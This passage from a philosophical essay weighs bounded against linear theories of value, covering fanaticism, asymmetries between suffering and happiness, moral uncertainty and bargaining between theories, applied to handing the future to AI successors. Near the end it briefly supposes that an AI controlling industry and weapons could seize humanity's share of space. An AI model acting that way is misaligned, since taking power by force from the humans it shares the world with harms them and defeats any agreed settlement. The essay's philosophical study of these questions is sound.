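Suppose someone ranks one sure unit of good at least as high as a tiny chance of any prize. She is also extremely unsure how much good or bad the Indus civilization contained. If her uncertainty is wide enough, one extra unit hardly changes the chance that the world's total will reach any given level. A tiny chance of a large enough prize makes reaching every level at least as likely as the sure unit does, and some levels more likely, so she must prefer the long shot. Yet if she learned the true figure for the Indus civilization, she would no longer prefer the long shot, whatever that figure was. Wilkinson thinks it irrational to hold a preference that every possible discovery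 would overturn.

But reckless choosers have the same kind of preference, as Russell showed in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021). Imagine two independent games like the St Petersburg gamble, where the second is clearly better because its prizes are slightly higher. Once the second has paid out, its finite prize is worth less than the unplayed first game. A player who prefers the second game therefore knows that she will lose that preference when she learns the result, whatever it is. So the principle that makes the Indus Valley argument persuasive also counts against its conclusion.

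Russell finds a similar flaw in the demand that distant lives should never affect how we rank gambles here. The example starts with the ordinary St Petersburg gamble, W, with happy lives as prizes. Gambles X and Y depend on W's outcome and a single coin toss. If the coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, they swap. X and Y each have the same chances as a version of W that creates one life fewer, so W is better than either. If we put one gamble here and the other in a distant galaxy, and what happens in one place never affects the ranking in the other, two copies of W must be better than X and Y together, even though both pairs always create the same total number of lives.

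So anyone who counts only the number of happy lives must accept some dependence on distant events or give up very basic reasoning about gambles. The contradiction arises only with gambles that have infinitely many possible results. In ordinary cases, distant lives affect choices under bounded value but not under linear value, which remains a real disadvantage of bounded value.

Russell also describes a bounded theory that keeps distant lives irrelevant by capping the value of each region of space separately and then adding up the regions' values. This theory would give little support to caution. If the secure human future reached half the cap for one galaxy, and successors nearly reached the cap in each of a thousand galaxies, the threshold would be about 1 in 2,000.

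Tarsney prefers a middle position, that reason doesn't always determine how a sure good compares with a long shot. People could then refuse most long shots without claiming they were worse, as long as their choices never added up to a guaranteed loss. This position would allow someone to decline the successor gamble, but also to accept it.

### A transition that is 99.9 per cent safe

A bounded theory can be timid, meaning that it turns down some small risks for enormous gains, and still accept others. Suppose engineers could offer a move to a vastly larger civilization with a 99.9 per cent chance of success and a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction. If a civilization of size *x* has value *x*/(*x* + 1), and the human future has size 1, then a sure human future is worth 0.5 and the transition almost 0.999. The chooser should accept, and should do so even if the new civilization were just over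 0.2 per cent larger.

The table shows how this depends on *c*, the amount of good at which the curve *x*/(*x* + *c*) reaches half its ceiling. The human future again contains one unit of good and is certain to last.

| *c* | Chance of success needed for a vast civilization | Growth that justifies a 0.1% risk to the human future | Size at which no growth justifies a 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 0.1% | about 19,000 units |
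| 1 | 50% | 0.2% | about 1,000 units |
| 0.1 | 91% | 1.1% | about 100 units |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | none | just under 1 unit |

Only the last chooser refuses the transition however large the gain, because she thinks the human future already has more than 99.9 per cent of all possible value. Hardly anyone who fears the successor gamble needs to believe that. She too would accept the transition if humanity faced even a 1 per cent risk of its own.

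With a more plausible *c*, the extreme refusals begin only when a civilization is much larger. When *c* is 1, a civilization a thousand times the size of utopia would reject a 0.1 per cent risk even for the chance to fill the reachable universe. This implication is strange, and it is a fair objection to the theory. However, successors or our distant descendants might face that choice, and it does not affect whether people today should demand a 50 per cent chance of success.

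The devil's paradox is also much weaker in a finite universe. Growing from 1 unit of good to the 10^36 that might be within reach takes only 36 tenfold steps. Someone who accepted a 0.1 per cent risk at each step would still have a 96 per cent chance of surviving them all. The bounded chooser with *c* = 1 would stop after three steps, with a 99.7 per cent chance of surviving. The two choosers disagree about whether the last 33 steps are worth an extra risk of about 3 percentage points, and it isn't obvious that continuing is reckless.

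Moderate caution and refusal however large the gain therefore need different evidence. Tarsney's paper opens with a choice between hundreds of millions of good years for all sentient life on Earth and a gamble with a one-in-10^100 chance of something better and annihilation otherwise. Most people would refuse the gamble however good the prize was. Like refusing MacAskill and Assadi's gamble, this implies a ceiling on value, but the ceiling could be almost 10^100 times the value of the safe future. Value could then be practically linear up to 10^36 units, in which case the chooser would hand the future to successors even with one chance in a trillion of success. Aversion to such long odds is therefore not evidence that the ceiling is low.

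Moderate caution requires only that the value curve flatten early enough, even if value has no upper limit. If value grows with the logarithm of the number of people, and utopia has 10^11 people while the largest possible civilization has 10^47, the chance of success must be at least 23 per cent to justify risking utopia for the larger civilization. Someone with this view would refuse a 10 per cent chance of success and accept the 99.9 per cent safe transition. If the possible gains were unlimited, she would accept any small risk for a large enough gain.

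Her difficulty is that nobody can be certain what physics allows. Suppose successors have a one-in-a-million chance of finding a way to support 10^1,000,000,000 lives. On her logarithmic curve, that chance alone would be worth about 90 times as much as the secure human future, so she should hand over to them. Wilkinson's positronium research is a possibility of this kind.

She could block it by having value follow the logarithm up to 10^47 people and level off soon afterwards. That would keep the 23 per cent threshold and confine the timid refusals to extremely large civilizations. But it would be suspiciously convenient if additional happy lives stopped adding value at about the number the reachable universe can hold.

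## Futures worse than extinction

A handover to AI could turn out worse than an empty universe, and so could a future that humans control. It therefore matters whether bad value levels off, as good value may.

*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a future in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. A decision-maker can let this happen or use a powerful new technology. With probability *p*, the technology painlessly ends civilization before the suffering starts. Otherwise, the suffering happens with ten times as many victims.

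Suppose a hell with ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, so that the smaller hell is worth −1 and the larger one −10. The technology then has an expected value of −10 × (1 − *p*), which is better than −1 only if *p* is above 0.9. The paper gives the condition as *p* "less than 0.1", which appears to be a slip, since 0.1 is the highest acceptable value of 1 − *p*, the chance of the larger hell.

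If badness levels off, a much smaller chance of a painless end is enough. Suppose the smaller hell contains 10^25 minds, Bostrom's estimate of how many simulated minds one star could support. If each is as miserable as a person in utopia is happy, the total is 10^14 units of suffering.

| Badness of *s* units of suffering | Lowest acceptable chance of a painless end |
|---|---|
| *s* (linear) | 90% |
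| √*s* | 68% |
| ln(1 + *s*) | 7% |
| *s*/(*s* + 1) | about 1 in 110 trillion |

Someone who accepts the last curve would accept a tenfold increase in the suffering of an entire solar system in exchange for a one in 110 trillion chance of preventing that suffering. They are extremely risk-seeking about suffering because they think the original amount is already almost as bad as anything could be.

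MacAskill and Assadi don't find the right threshold obvious, but they think it fairly plausible that badness grows in proportion to size. Making a wonderful society ten times bigger doesn't seem to make it close to ten times better, whereas a hell ten times bigger seems many times worse. They also think that a big enough expansion could always make a hell twice as bad, so badness has no limit.

### Can suffering stop mattering?

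Parfit reached the same view by comparing two hells. In one, ten innocent people each suffer great agony for fifty years. In the other, ten million people suffer the same agony for fifty years minus a day. Each person in the second hell suffers slightly less, but the total suffering is almost a million times greater. Anyone who limits how bad suffering can be must say that, past some total, it hardly matters if more people endure extreme agony. Parfit found this much harder to believe than the Repugnant Conclusion.

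A limit on badness also leads to what Beckstead and Thomas call negative timidity, which means refusing a huge reduction in possible suffering because it would make suffering slightly more likely. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of 10^14 units of suffering, and we could cut the amount to 1,000 units by raising the chance to 50.1 per cent. If the badness of *s* units is *s*/(*s* + 1), the cut would increase expected badness from 0.5000 to 0.5005, so someone minimising expected badness would refuse it.

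Without a limit on how bad a future can be, anyone who maximises expected value is negatively reckless. She would accept any amount of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger amount. Beckstead and Thomas find this about as counterintuitive as ordinary recklessness, but they think negative timidity is especially implausible.

Someone who believes there is a limit to how good the future can be, but no limit to how bad it can be, is therefore timid about happiness and reckless about suffering. The limit stops her from staking everything on a remote chance of an extremely good future, but a remote chance of an extremely bad one can still dominate her decisions.

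### A ceiling without a floor

This combination can make human survival look bad. The argument in *Beyond Existential Risk* goes roughly as follows.

1. Common-sense utopia is close to the ceiling, so no future can be much better than it.
2. About 10^22 star systems are within reach, and filling even one of them with suffering would be at least as bad as utopia is good.
3. Badness adds up across star systems, so the worst possible future is at least 10^22 times as bad as utopia is good.
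4. If the chance of that future is more than about 1 in 10^22, the expected loss from survival is greater than the expected gain.

The chance that a fair coin lands heads 73 times in a row is roughly one in 10^22, and nobody could show that the risk is lower than that. MacAskill and Assadi expect a very small but non-zero number of future actors to try to make things as bad as possible. They conclude that, on this view, promoting human extinction might be one of the best things to do. They present this implication as a reason not to base an argument on the theory, and they do not recommend extinction. Even someone who accepted the theory could think it wrong to kill people to bring about a better outcome, and could try to make the worst futures less likely instead.

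Mogensen says that any minimally plausible moral outlook must prefer extinction if a high enough proportion of future lives would be horrible. The strange part is that such a small probability of a terrible future is enough to make extinction preferable. If value were linear in both directions, and the best future were as good as the worst one is bad, the best future would outweigh the worst whenever it was more likely. Because the ceiling limits the value of good futures, the best future can offset little of the worst. Replacing the ceiling with a logarithmic curve hardly helps, because 10^36 units of happiness would then be worth 83, while the same amount of suffering would be worth −10^36.

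### Why size becomes a danger

A civilization confined to Earth could contain much less suffering than one that spreads across galaxies. In the table below, everyone in a civilization is either as happy as the people of utopia or equally miserable. Happiness has the value *x*/(*x* + 1), and badness is linear. The last column gives the chance of misery at which the civilization is worth no more than extinction. The second row applies Bostrom's estimate to the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is about half a billionth of the Sun's output.

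| Civilization | Size in units | Chance of misery that cancels out the good |
|---|---|---|
| A hundred billion people | 1 | 1 in 3 |
| Simulated minds powered by the sunlight reaching Earth | 45,000 | 1 in 45,000 |
| Simulated minds around one star | 10^14 | 1 in 10^14 |
| Simulated minds around 10^22 stars | 10^36 | 1 in 10^36 |

If value were linear throughout, the last column would be 1 in 2 in every row. The numbers are the same for human and artificial minds, so the asymmetry counts against any large expansion by either.

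Suppose successors have a 90 per cent chance of creating 10 billion units of good. If there is no risk that they create vast suffering instead, this gamble is much better than a secure human future worth 0.5. But if the chance that they create 10 billion units of suffering is more than 4 in 100 billion, the human future is better. If that chance is more than 9 in 100 billion, extinction is also better than the gamble.

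The human future is also worth less than extinction if there is more than a 1-in-20-billion chance that people will one day spread through space and create that much suffering. Nobody could be anywhere near that sure that humanity would stay small or kind. Mogensen points out that animal suffering on an Earth without people would eventually end as the Sun grew brighter. A surviving humanity could spread suffering much further and make it last much longer.

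Successors that waste most of their resources can still get very close to the ceiling on value, but not if they also cause much suffering. Suppose their resources could produce 10 billion units of good or 10 billion units of suffering. If they spent a millionth of those resources on good lives and 1 per cent on suffering, the total would be about −100 million. Dividing space between humans and successors would not help much, because one well-run human region could never make up for suffering on that scale.

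This argument does not make an AI takeover attractive, because the painless end it considers is an end to all advanced civilization, and an AI that killed everyone might go on to settle the galaxies. Mogensen notes that human survival may seem safer in that case, because human values are easier to predict. Someone who accepts the asymmetry therefore has a strong reason to oppose a handover to AI, but the same reason counts against humanity's expansion and probably against its survival.

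### Giving suffering a fixed extra weight

A more moderate asymmetry, on which suffering counts for more than happiness but only by a fixed factor, would avoid this result. Mogensen explains that critical-level theories and prioritarianism have a similar effect. With a critical level of 1, a life at 10 adds 9 to the value of the world, while a life at −10 subtracts 11. Prioritarianism applies a concave function to wellbeing, which also makes the bad life count for more.

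If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, a large civilization is good on balance as long as a wonderful future is more than ten times as likely as an equally large terrible one. Many people could believe the odds are that good for humanity, and some might believe the same of AI.

The factor may partly reflect human biology. MacAskill and Assadi observe that it is much easier to cause a person terrible pain than rapturous joy, and they offer an evolutionary explanation. An animal can lose its whole reproductive future within minutes, but it can't gain as much in that time. Minds with a different origin might have joys as intense as the worst human pain.

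This reply requires happiness to keep adding up, so the value of the future is no longer bounded. A gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 10 billion units of good and a 0.5 per cent chance of equally large suffering would be worth 500 million units, compared with 1 for the secure human future. The case for caution would then depend almost entirely on how likely paradise is compared with hell.

Critical levels have another drawback. Mogensen discusses Robin Hanson's forecast of an economy run by emulations of human brains, in which copies that exist for only minutes or hours do most of the work. Such a copy might enjoy its existence, but its lifetime welfare would probably fall below any critical level high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. A civilization made up mostly of these copies would then count as a catastrophe, even if none of them suffered.

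### A floor far below zero

Another option is to keep the ceiling and add a floor much further from zero. If the worst possible future were a thousand times as bad as the best one is good, survival would be worthwhile as long as the chance of the worst was below about 1 in 1,000.

But a solar system full of suffering would already be near that floor. If the badness of an amount of suffering *s* is *Ls*/(*s* + *L*), it rises almost linearly at first and levels off at *L*. When *L* is 1,000, the chooser would accept an almost certain tenfold increase in the solar-system hell in exchange for a 1-in-110-billion chance of a painless end. When *L* is 10^14, the chooser would require a more sensible 45 per cent chance, but a 1-in-10^14 risk of the worst future is then enough to make survival bad again.

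The same tension arises with other curves. A hell of one unit must grow tenfold 36 times to reach 10^36 units. If the largest hell can be at most a hundred times as bad as the smallest, each tenfold increase can make things only about 14 per cent worse on average. At that rate, a 12 per cent chance of a painless end would justify an 88 per cent chance of ten times as many victims.

A logarithmic curve for badness may be the best compromise. The worst future would then be about 83 times as bad as the ceiling is good, so a 1 per cent chance of it would not quite outweigh a near-certainty of paradise. But someone using this curve would still accept the solar-system gamble for a 7 per cent chance of a painless end, and few people who imagine the extra victims will find that acceptable.

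### Limiting only the value of extra happy lives

The ceiling could instead apply only to the value of adding happy lives. Making lives better and preventing misery would still add value without limit. This answers the argument against survival only if lives can become astronomically better than ours, because the badness of suffering still grows with the number of victims.

Parfit showed that this view also has odd consequences for populations that are almost entirely happy. If extra happy lives have stopped adding value while extra suffering still counts, then ten billion people whose lives are about as good as the average life today are a better outcome than a large enough population whose lives are much better but each include some intense suffering. Parfit called this the Ridiculous Conclusion. One can avoid it by holding that additional suffering makes the world worse only when it occurs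 in a life not worth living or happens to someone who would have existed anyway.

But some lives will not be worth living, even in a very good civilization. Parfit imagines that one person in every ten billion has a disease that makes life worse than nothing, while everyone else flourishes. Suppose that the happy lives in each century are worth *n*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of people in tens of billions, so that their value never reaches 1. Suppose also that each miserable life subtracts a ten-billionth. If 10^21 people live in a single century, the happy lives are worth almost 1 and the miserable ones −10, for a total of about −9. If the same people live ten billion at a time over 100 billion centuries, the total is about 50 billion, though only the timing of their lives has changed. Parfit called this the Absurd Conclusion.

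If a single limit applies to all of history, value no longer depends on timing, but both versions are then worth −9. A successor civilization of 10^21 people would be worse than extinction even though 99.99999999 per cent of them had wonderful lives.

Bounded total utilitarianism avoids this because it subtracts misery from happiness before applying the curve, so the same civilization stays very close to the ceiling. However, once a civilization has 10 billion units of good, adding a hundred billion people in agony lowers its value by only about 10^−20 of the ceiling. That conflicts with Parfit's claim that other people's happiness can't make such suffering any less bad. A defender of the ceiling must accept either that mass agony hardly matters in a large enough paradise or that a few unlucky people can make the paradise worse than nothing.

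Parfit concluded that we must abandon the limit on positive value. He considered two other ways to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. On the Lexical View, no number of mediocre lives is as good as one blissful life. On the other view, extra lives add no value if their quality is below a "Valueless Level", but add value without limit above it.

Both have implausible results of their own. With a Valueless Level, a future with one miserable person for every ten billion whose lives fell just short of the level would be worse than no future. A large enough population just above the level would also be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. If the lives of AI successors were well above the level, their numbers would count in full. Leaving aside the risk of hell, the successor gamble would again be worth taking at about one chance in ten billion.

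## Acting under uncertainty about how value grows

Both a ceiling on value and Parfit's alternatives to it have implausible results, so nobody should be certain how value grows. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident that *x* units of good have the value *x*/(*x* + 1), and 10 per cent confident that value is linear. If she were sure of the bounded theory, she would demand a 50 per cent chance of success before handing over to successors who could create 10 billion units of good. If she were sure of the linear theory, one chance in 10 billion would be enough. Philosophers disagree about how she should act when her credence, or degree of confidence, is divided between theories.

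### Averaging across theories

The most popular answer, which Greaves and Ord call maximising expected moral value, treats doubt about ethics like doubt about the weather. It ranks options by their average value across moral theories, weighting each theory by the person's credence in it. On this approach, the stakes matter as well as the credences, so someone with 60 per cent credence in theories that make one option slightly better should still reject it if it is vastly worse on the remaining theories.

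Averaging the values that different moral theories assign to an outcome requires a common scale. Greaves and Ord compare a population of 4 people with one of 16 less happy people. The larger population is ahead by 200 on the Total View and behind by 25 on the Average View, so with equal credence in both views it is ahead by 87.5 on average. But the Average View doesn't fix the size of its units. If we multiply all its values by a million, it still ranks every outcome and gamble as before, but the smaller population is now far ahead when we average the two views.

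The choice of scale also affects whether the successor gamble is worth taking. Suppose first that the secure human future has a value of 1 on both theories. Successful successors are then worth 2 on the bounded theory and 10 billion on the linear one, so their expected value is about a billion (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 billion). The gamble is worth taking if the chance of success is above 1 in a billion, a threshold only ten times higher than if she were certain that value is linear. She would require at least a 10 per cent chance of success only if her credence in linear value were below one in a billion.

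Suppose instead that the gap in value between nothing and successful successors is 1 on both theories. The human future is worth 0.5 on the bounded theory and a ten-billionth on the linear one, so its average value is 0.45 and the threshold is 45 per cent. Even with equal credence in the two theories, the threshold would be 25 per cent.

### Choosing a scale

One way to choose is to find cases where the theories agree. The curve *x*/(*x* + 1) is almost a straight line while *x* is small, so the two theories agree about the relative value of the first few million lives. It seems natural to give those lives the same value under both. The human future is then worth 0.55 on average, and the threshold is about 1 in 1.8 billion.

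Other methods match the overall spread of the theories' values, regardless of what the theories are about. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists five methods, which the table applies to the same example. The table assumes that the best and worst physically possible outcomes are 10 billion units of good and 10 billion units of suffering. A failed gamble still produces nothing, so the possible suffering affects only the scale. In the third column, suffering mirrors happiness under the bounded theory, with a floor at −1. In the last column, the badness of suffering under that theory grows linearly with its amount.

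| Method | What the theories agree on | Threshold if badness has a floor | Threshold if badness is linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-zero | Gap between the best outcome and nothing | 45% | 45% |
| Range | Gap between the best and worst outcomes | 45% | 1 in a billion |
| Worst-zero | Gap between the worst outcome and nothing | 45% | 1 in 1.8 billion |
| Variance | How widely values vary, here over four equally weighted outcomes (best, worst, human future, nothing) | 45% | 1 in 1.2 billion |
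| Standard value | Gap between two chosen outcomes, here the human future and nothing | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

MacAskill and Assadi find that none of these methods makes the best futures better on a bounded theory than on an unbounded one. Under Range and Best-zero, the best futures are equally good on both theories. Under the other three methods, they are worse on the bounded theory if it allows suffering to be much worse than the best future is good. The result for Range depends on measuring from the worst outcome. If we measure from nothing, as the gamble requires, and badness is linear, the best future is worth about 5 billion times as much on the linear theory as on the bounded one.

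This is a problem for anyone who accepts a ceiling on value but no floor. MacAskill and Assadi do not endorse that combination, but they think a floor is very implausible, so the combination is hard to avoid for someone who believes in a ceiling. If she also has 10 per cent credence in linear value, she stays cautious only if she uses Best-zero. But Best-zero has the strange consequence that creating the first happy person in an empty world matters 10 billion times as much if value is bounded as it does if value is linear, even though the theories seem to disagree only about what happens when there are many more people.

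Matching theories on ordinary cases has a different drawback, which MacAskill and Assadi describe for theories about how much better the best use of resources is than a typical one. Suppose a theory on which the factor is a thousand outweighs a more credible theory on which it is ten. A theory on which it is a hundred thousand will then outweigh both, unless it is less than a hundredth as credible as the thousandfold theory, and nobody knows enough to justify such a steep drop. The same reasoning applies to a factor of ten billion and beyond, so the expected value has no limit, as in the St Petersburg gamble. MacAskill and Assadi suspect that methods with this result give extreme theories too much weight.

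### How the larger stakes take over

Greaves and Ord show that the linear theory's influence is part of a wider pattern. They divide credence among the Total View, the Average View, variable value views that limit how much value extra people can add, and theories on which only some people count, such as those already alive. They examine three choices: adding a person with below-average wellbeing, risking extinction for a present benefit, and settling other planets. In each case, averaging across the theories, weighted by credence, favours the option that is better on the Total View once the population is large enough, however small the credence in that view. This happens because, as the population grows, the other theories' case for the opposite option stays limited or shrinks to nothing, while the Total View's stakes grow without limit relative to theirs.

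Real populations may well be large enough for the Total View to dominate. In one of Greaves and Ord's calculations, everyone alive gives up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime wellbeing to cut the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. The calculation assumes that humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion people per century. The sacrifice is worth making if credence in the Total View is more than about 1 per cent of the credence in a theory that counts only existing people. For a plan to settle 100,000 planets, the threshold is about 1 in 100 million. Both calculations assume that the theories agree about the value of benefits to existing people. Greaves and Ord say that matching the spread of the theories' values instead makes it much harder, though still possible, for the Total View to dominate.

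The Total View supports safety in their extinction case because a large future is at risk. It supports the successor gamble only because the secure human future stays small. If we also give some credence to critical-level theories, they combine with the Total View into a single theory whose critical level is an average weighted by credence. For example, with 40 per cent credence in the Total View and 10 per cent in a critical level of 10, the combined level is 2. If the successors' lives fell below that level, their large numbers would count against creating them.

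Greaves and Ord agree that a minute credence in the goodness of burning cats for fun shouldn't decide what anyone does, which could be a reason to reject averaging itself. They think the Total View is different, because an honest enquirer should probably give it or a critical-level view at least 1 per cent credence. They are less comfortable that, however small the credence in these views, averaging ranks any happy population below some enormous population whose lives are barely above the combined critical level. Someone who adopted a limit on the value of numbers to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion would then have to act on something very close to it.

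Beckstead and Thomas reach a related result without comparing the sizes of value on different theories. They assume that each theory ranks gambles by expected utility, that the person does too, and that she never goes against a unanimous verdict. If every theory ranks one option at least as high as another, so does she, and if at least one theory also ranks it strictly higher, she prefers it. Harsanyi's theorem, with theories in place of people, then implies that her utility is a weighted sum of the theories' utilities, with a positive weight for each:

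*u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ*

If any of the theories has no upper limit, neither does the sum, so any credence in a reckless theory, such as linear value, makes the person reckless too.

The theorem doesn't specify how large the prize has to be. On the Best-zero scale in the running example, she would accept a one-in-a-million chance of success only if the prize were above 4.5 × 10^16 units, millions of times larger than the supposed best outcome. If 10^36 units were possible and she set the scale by that, she would demand a 45 per cent chance of getting all of it. Her recklessness would then matter only if prizes could exceed what she took to be the physical limit.

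### Alternatives to a shared scale

She could act on the theory she has most credence in, an approach called My Favourite Theory. This is inconsistent with the assumptions behind Beckstead and Thomas's result and would keep her threshold at 50 per cent. But the answer depends on how we count theories. If we divide her 90 per cent credence equally among ten bounded theories with slightly different ceilings, each gets 9 per cent. Linear value, at 10 per cent, becomes her favourite, and the threshold falls to 1 in 10 billion, though her opinions haven't changed. Greaves and Ord add that the approach can lead her to choose an option she is 90 per cent sure is much worse.

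Scaling by variance keeps the averaging but is meant to stop any theory from dominating merely because its numbers are large. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord defend it in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020) as the most plausible way to give theories an equal say. To use it, we must decide how much weight each possible outcome gets when we measure the spread of a theory's values. If the three outcomes (nothing, the human future and successful successors) get equal weight, the threshold is 46 per cent. If success gets a weight of only one in a million and the other two share the rest equally, the threshold drops below 2 per cent. The linear theory's spread then depends on a rare outcome, so scaling gives that outcome a very high value.

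Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that either approach can also recommend a series of choices that together have lower expected value than the opposite choices on every theory the person gives any credence.

### Dividing the future

A more promising idea is to imagine a delegate for each theory and ask what they would agree to. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a standard solution from bargaining theory that goes back to John Nash. In the running example, it selects the option that maximises

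*(B − B₀)^0.9 × (L − L₀)^0.1*

*B* and *L* are the option's expected values on the bounded and linear theories, *B₀* and *L₀* are the values if the delegates fail to agree, and the exponents are the credences. Multiplying all the linear theory's values by a million multiplies every option's score by the same factor, so the result doesn't depend on putting the two theories on a common scale.

If the human future would occupy only a small region anyway, the delegates have little to bargain about. If humans keep that region and successors take the rest of space, the bounded delegate loses nothing, and the linear delegate loses at most one unit of good in 10 billion.

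The delegates disagree more if humans could safely use however much space they were given. Suppose there are 10 billion plots of space, and humans would certainly create one unit of good on each plot they hold. Successors have a 10 per cent chance of creating 100 units on every plot they hold, and otherwise create nothing. The linear delegate wants successors to have every plot, since they would create an average of 10 units on each. The bounded delegate would prefer humans to have them all.

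If disagreement would leave each delegate with her worst option, the Nash solution gives humans 300,000 plots, or 0.003 per cent of the total. Each delegate gets more than 99.99 per cent of the most she could have got. If the credence in bounded value were only 10 per cent, humans would still get about 33,000 plots, enough to bring value under the bounded theory very close to its ceiling. The result is also fairly stable if disagreement would instead lead to a lottery that picks each delegate's favourite plan with a probability equal to the credence in her theory. Humans would then get 900,000 plots.

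Dividing the plots in proportion to credence would be much more wasteful. Humans would get 9 billion of them, which would add almost nothing to bounded value. The linear delegate would get only 19 per cent of her maximum. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) describes a version of internal bargaining that starts from a proportional division but lets the delegates trade. The bounded delegate could then give up nearly all her plots in return for better protection of the few she needs.

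People with different values could make the same deal. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers giving 0.01 per cent of resources to humans and 99.99 per cent to digital minds that can gain far more welfare from them than humans can. By total utilitarian standards, this would lose about 0.01 per cent of the possible value. From an ordinary human perspective, it might be more than 90 per cent as desirable as humans getting everything, because total wealth would be so large. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) suggests a similar division, in which the Milky Way becomes a common-sense utopia and total utilitarians get the other accessible galaxies.

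Greaves and Cotton-Barratt were not convinced that bargaining is the best theory of moral uncertainty. In their draft, they tentatively ranked it below at least one form of averaging, and the published *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* leaves open whether it is better than averaging on a structural scale such as variance. The outcome can also depend on when the bargaining is imagined to begin. Dai (2014), in *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?*, supposes that the delegates could have traded votes before they knew how large their universe was. The total utilitarian would have given up influence in small universes for more influence in enormous ones. If ours counts as small, the total utilitarian should now have little say, and the case for handing most of space to successors would be weaker.

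### When the future cannot be divided

If the only options are the secure human future and the whole gamble, the delegates can bargain only over the probability of each. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that, if disagreement would give each delegate the option she likes less, the solution is a lottery weighted by credence. Our chooser would have to accept a 90 per cent chance of keeping the human future and a 10 per cent chance of taking the gamble. If the gamble had a 1 per cent chance of success, this lottery would expose her to a 9.9 per cent risk of losing everything. If disagreement instead left humans in charge, the bounded delegate could refuse any gamble with less than a 50 per cent chance of success, and there would be no lottery.

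Dividing space also requires a stable border. MacAskill and Assadi think advanced civilizations could plausibly defend a star system against much stronger attackers, because the distances are enormous and defenders could shield themselves with clouds of dust. But humans and successors would start out in the same solar system, and an AI that controlled its industry and weapons could seize the human share before anyone reached another star. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* treats stability as the harder part of the problem, and suggests creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement.

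Threats could also ruin a stable division. Forethought points out that a group could extort resources by threatening to create things that others consider terrible. If a theory adds up happiness and suffering before applying a ceiling, carrying out a few of these threats would barely reduce the value of a vast, happy civilization. If it limits the value of happiness but counts suffering separately and without limit, carrying out the same threats could make the whole future worse than nothing.

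Bargaining helps much less when the credence is divided between two linear theories. Suppose only pleasure matters on one theory and only knowledge on the other. Unless the same minds can be rich in both, a plot used for one can't be used for the other, and neither delegate is satisfied with a small share. Forethought expects people to face this problem more often as they grow richer. Once they have satisfied the wants that level off, they will spend the rest of their wealth on wants that don't, so a deal may be easier to reach before they become rich. They must also reach it while enough different people still hold power, since a single ruler with linear values would not need to share with anyone else.
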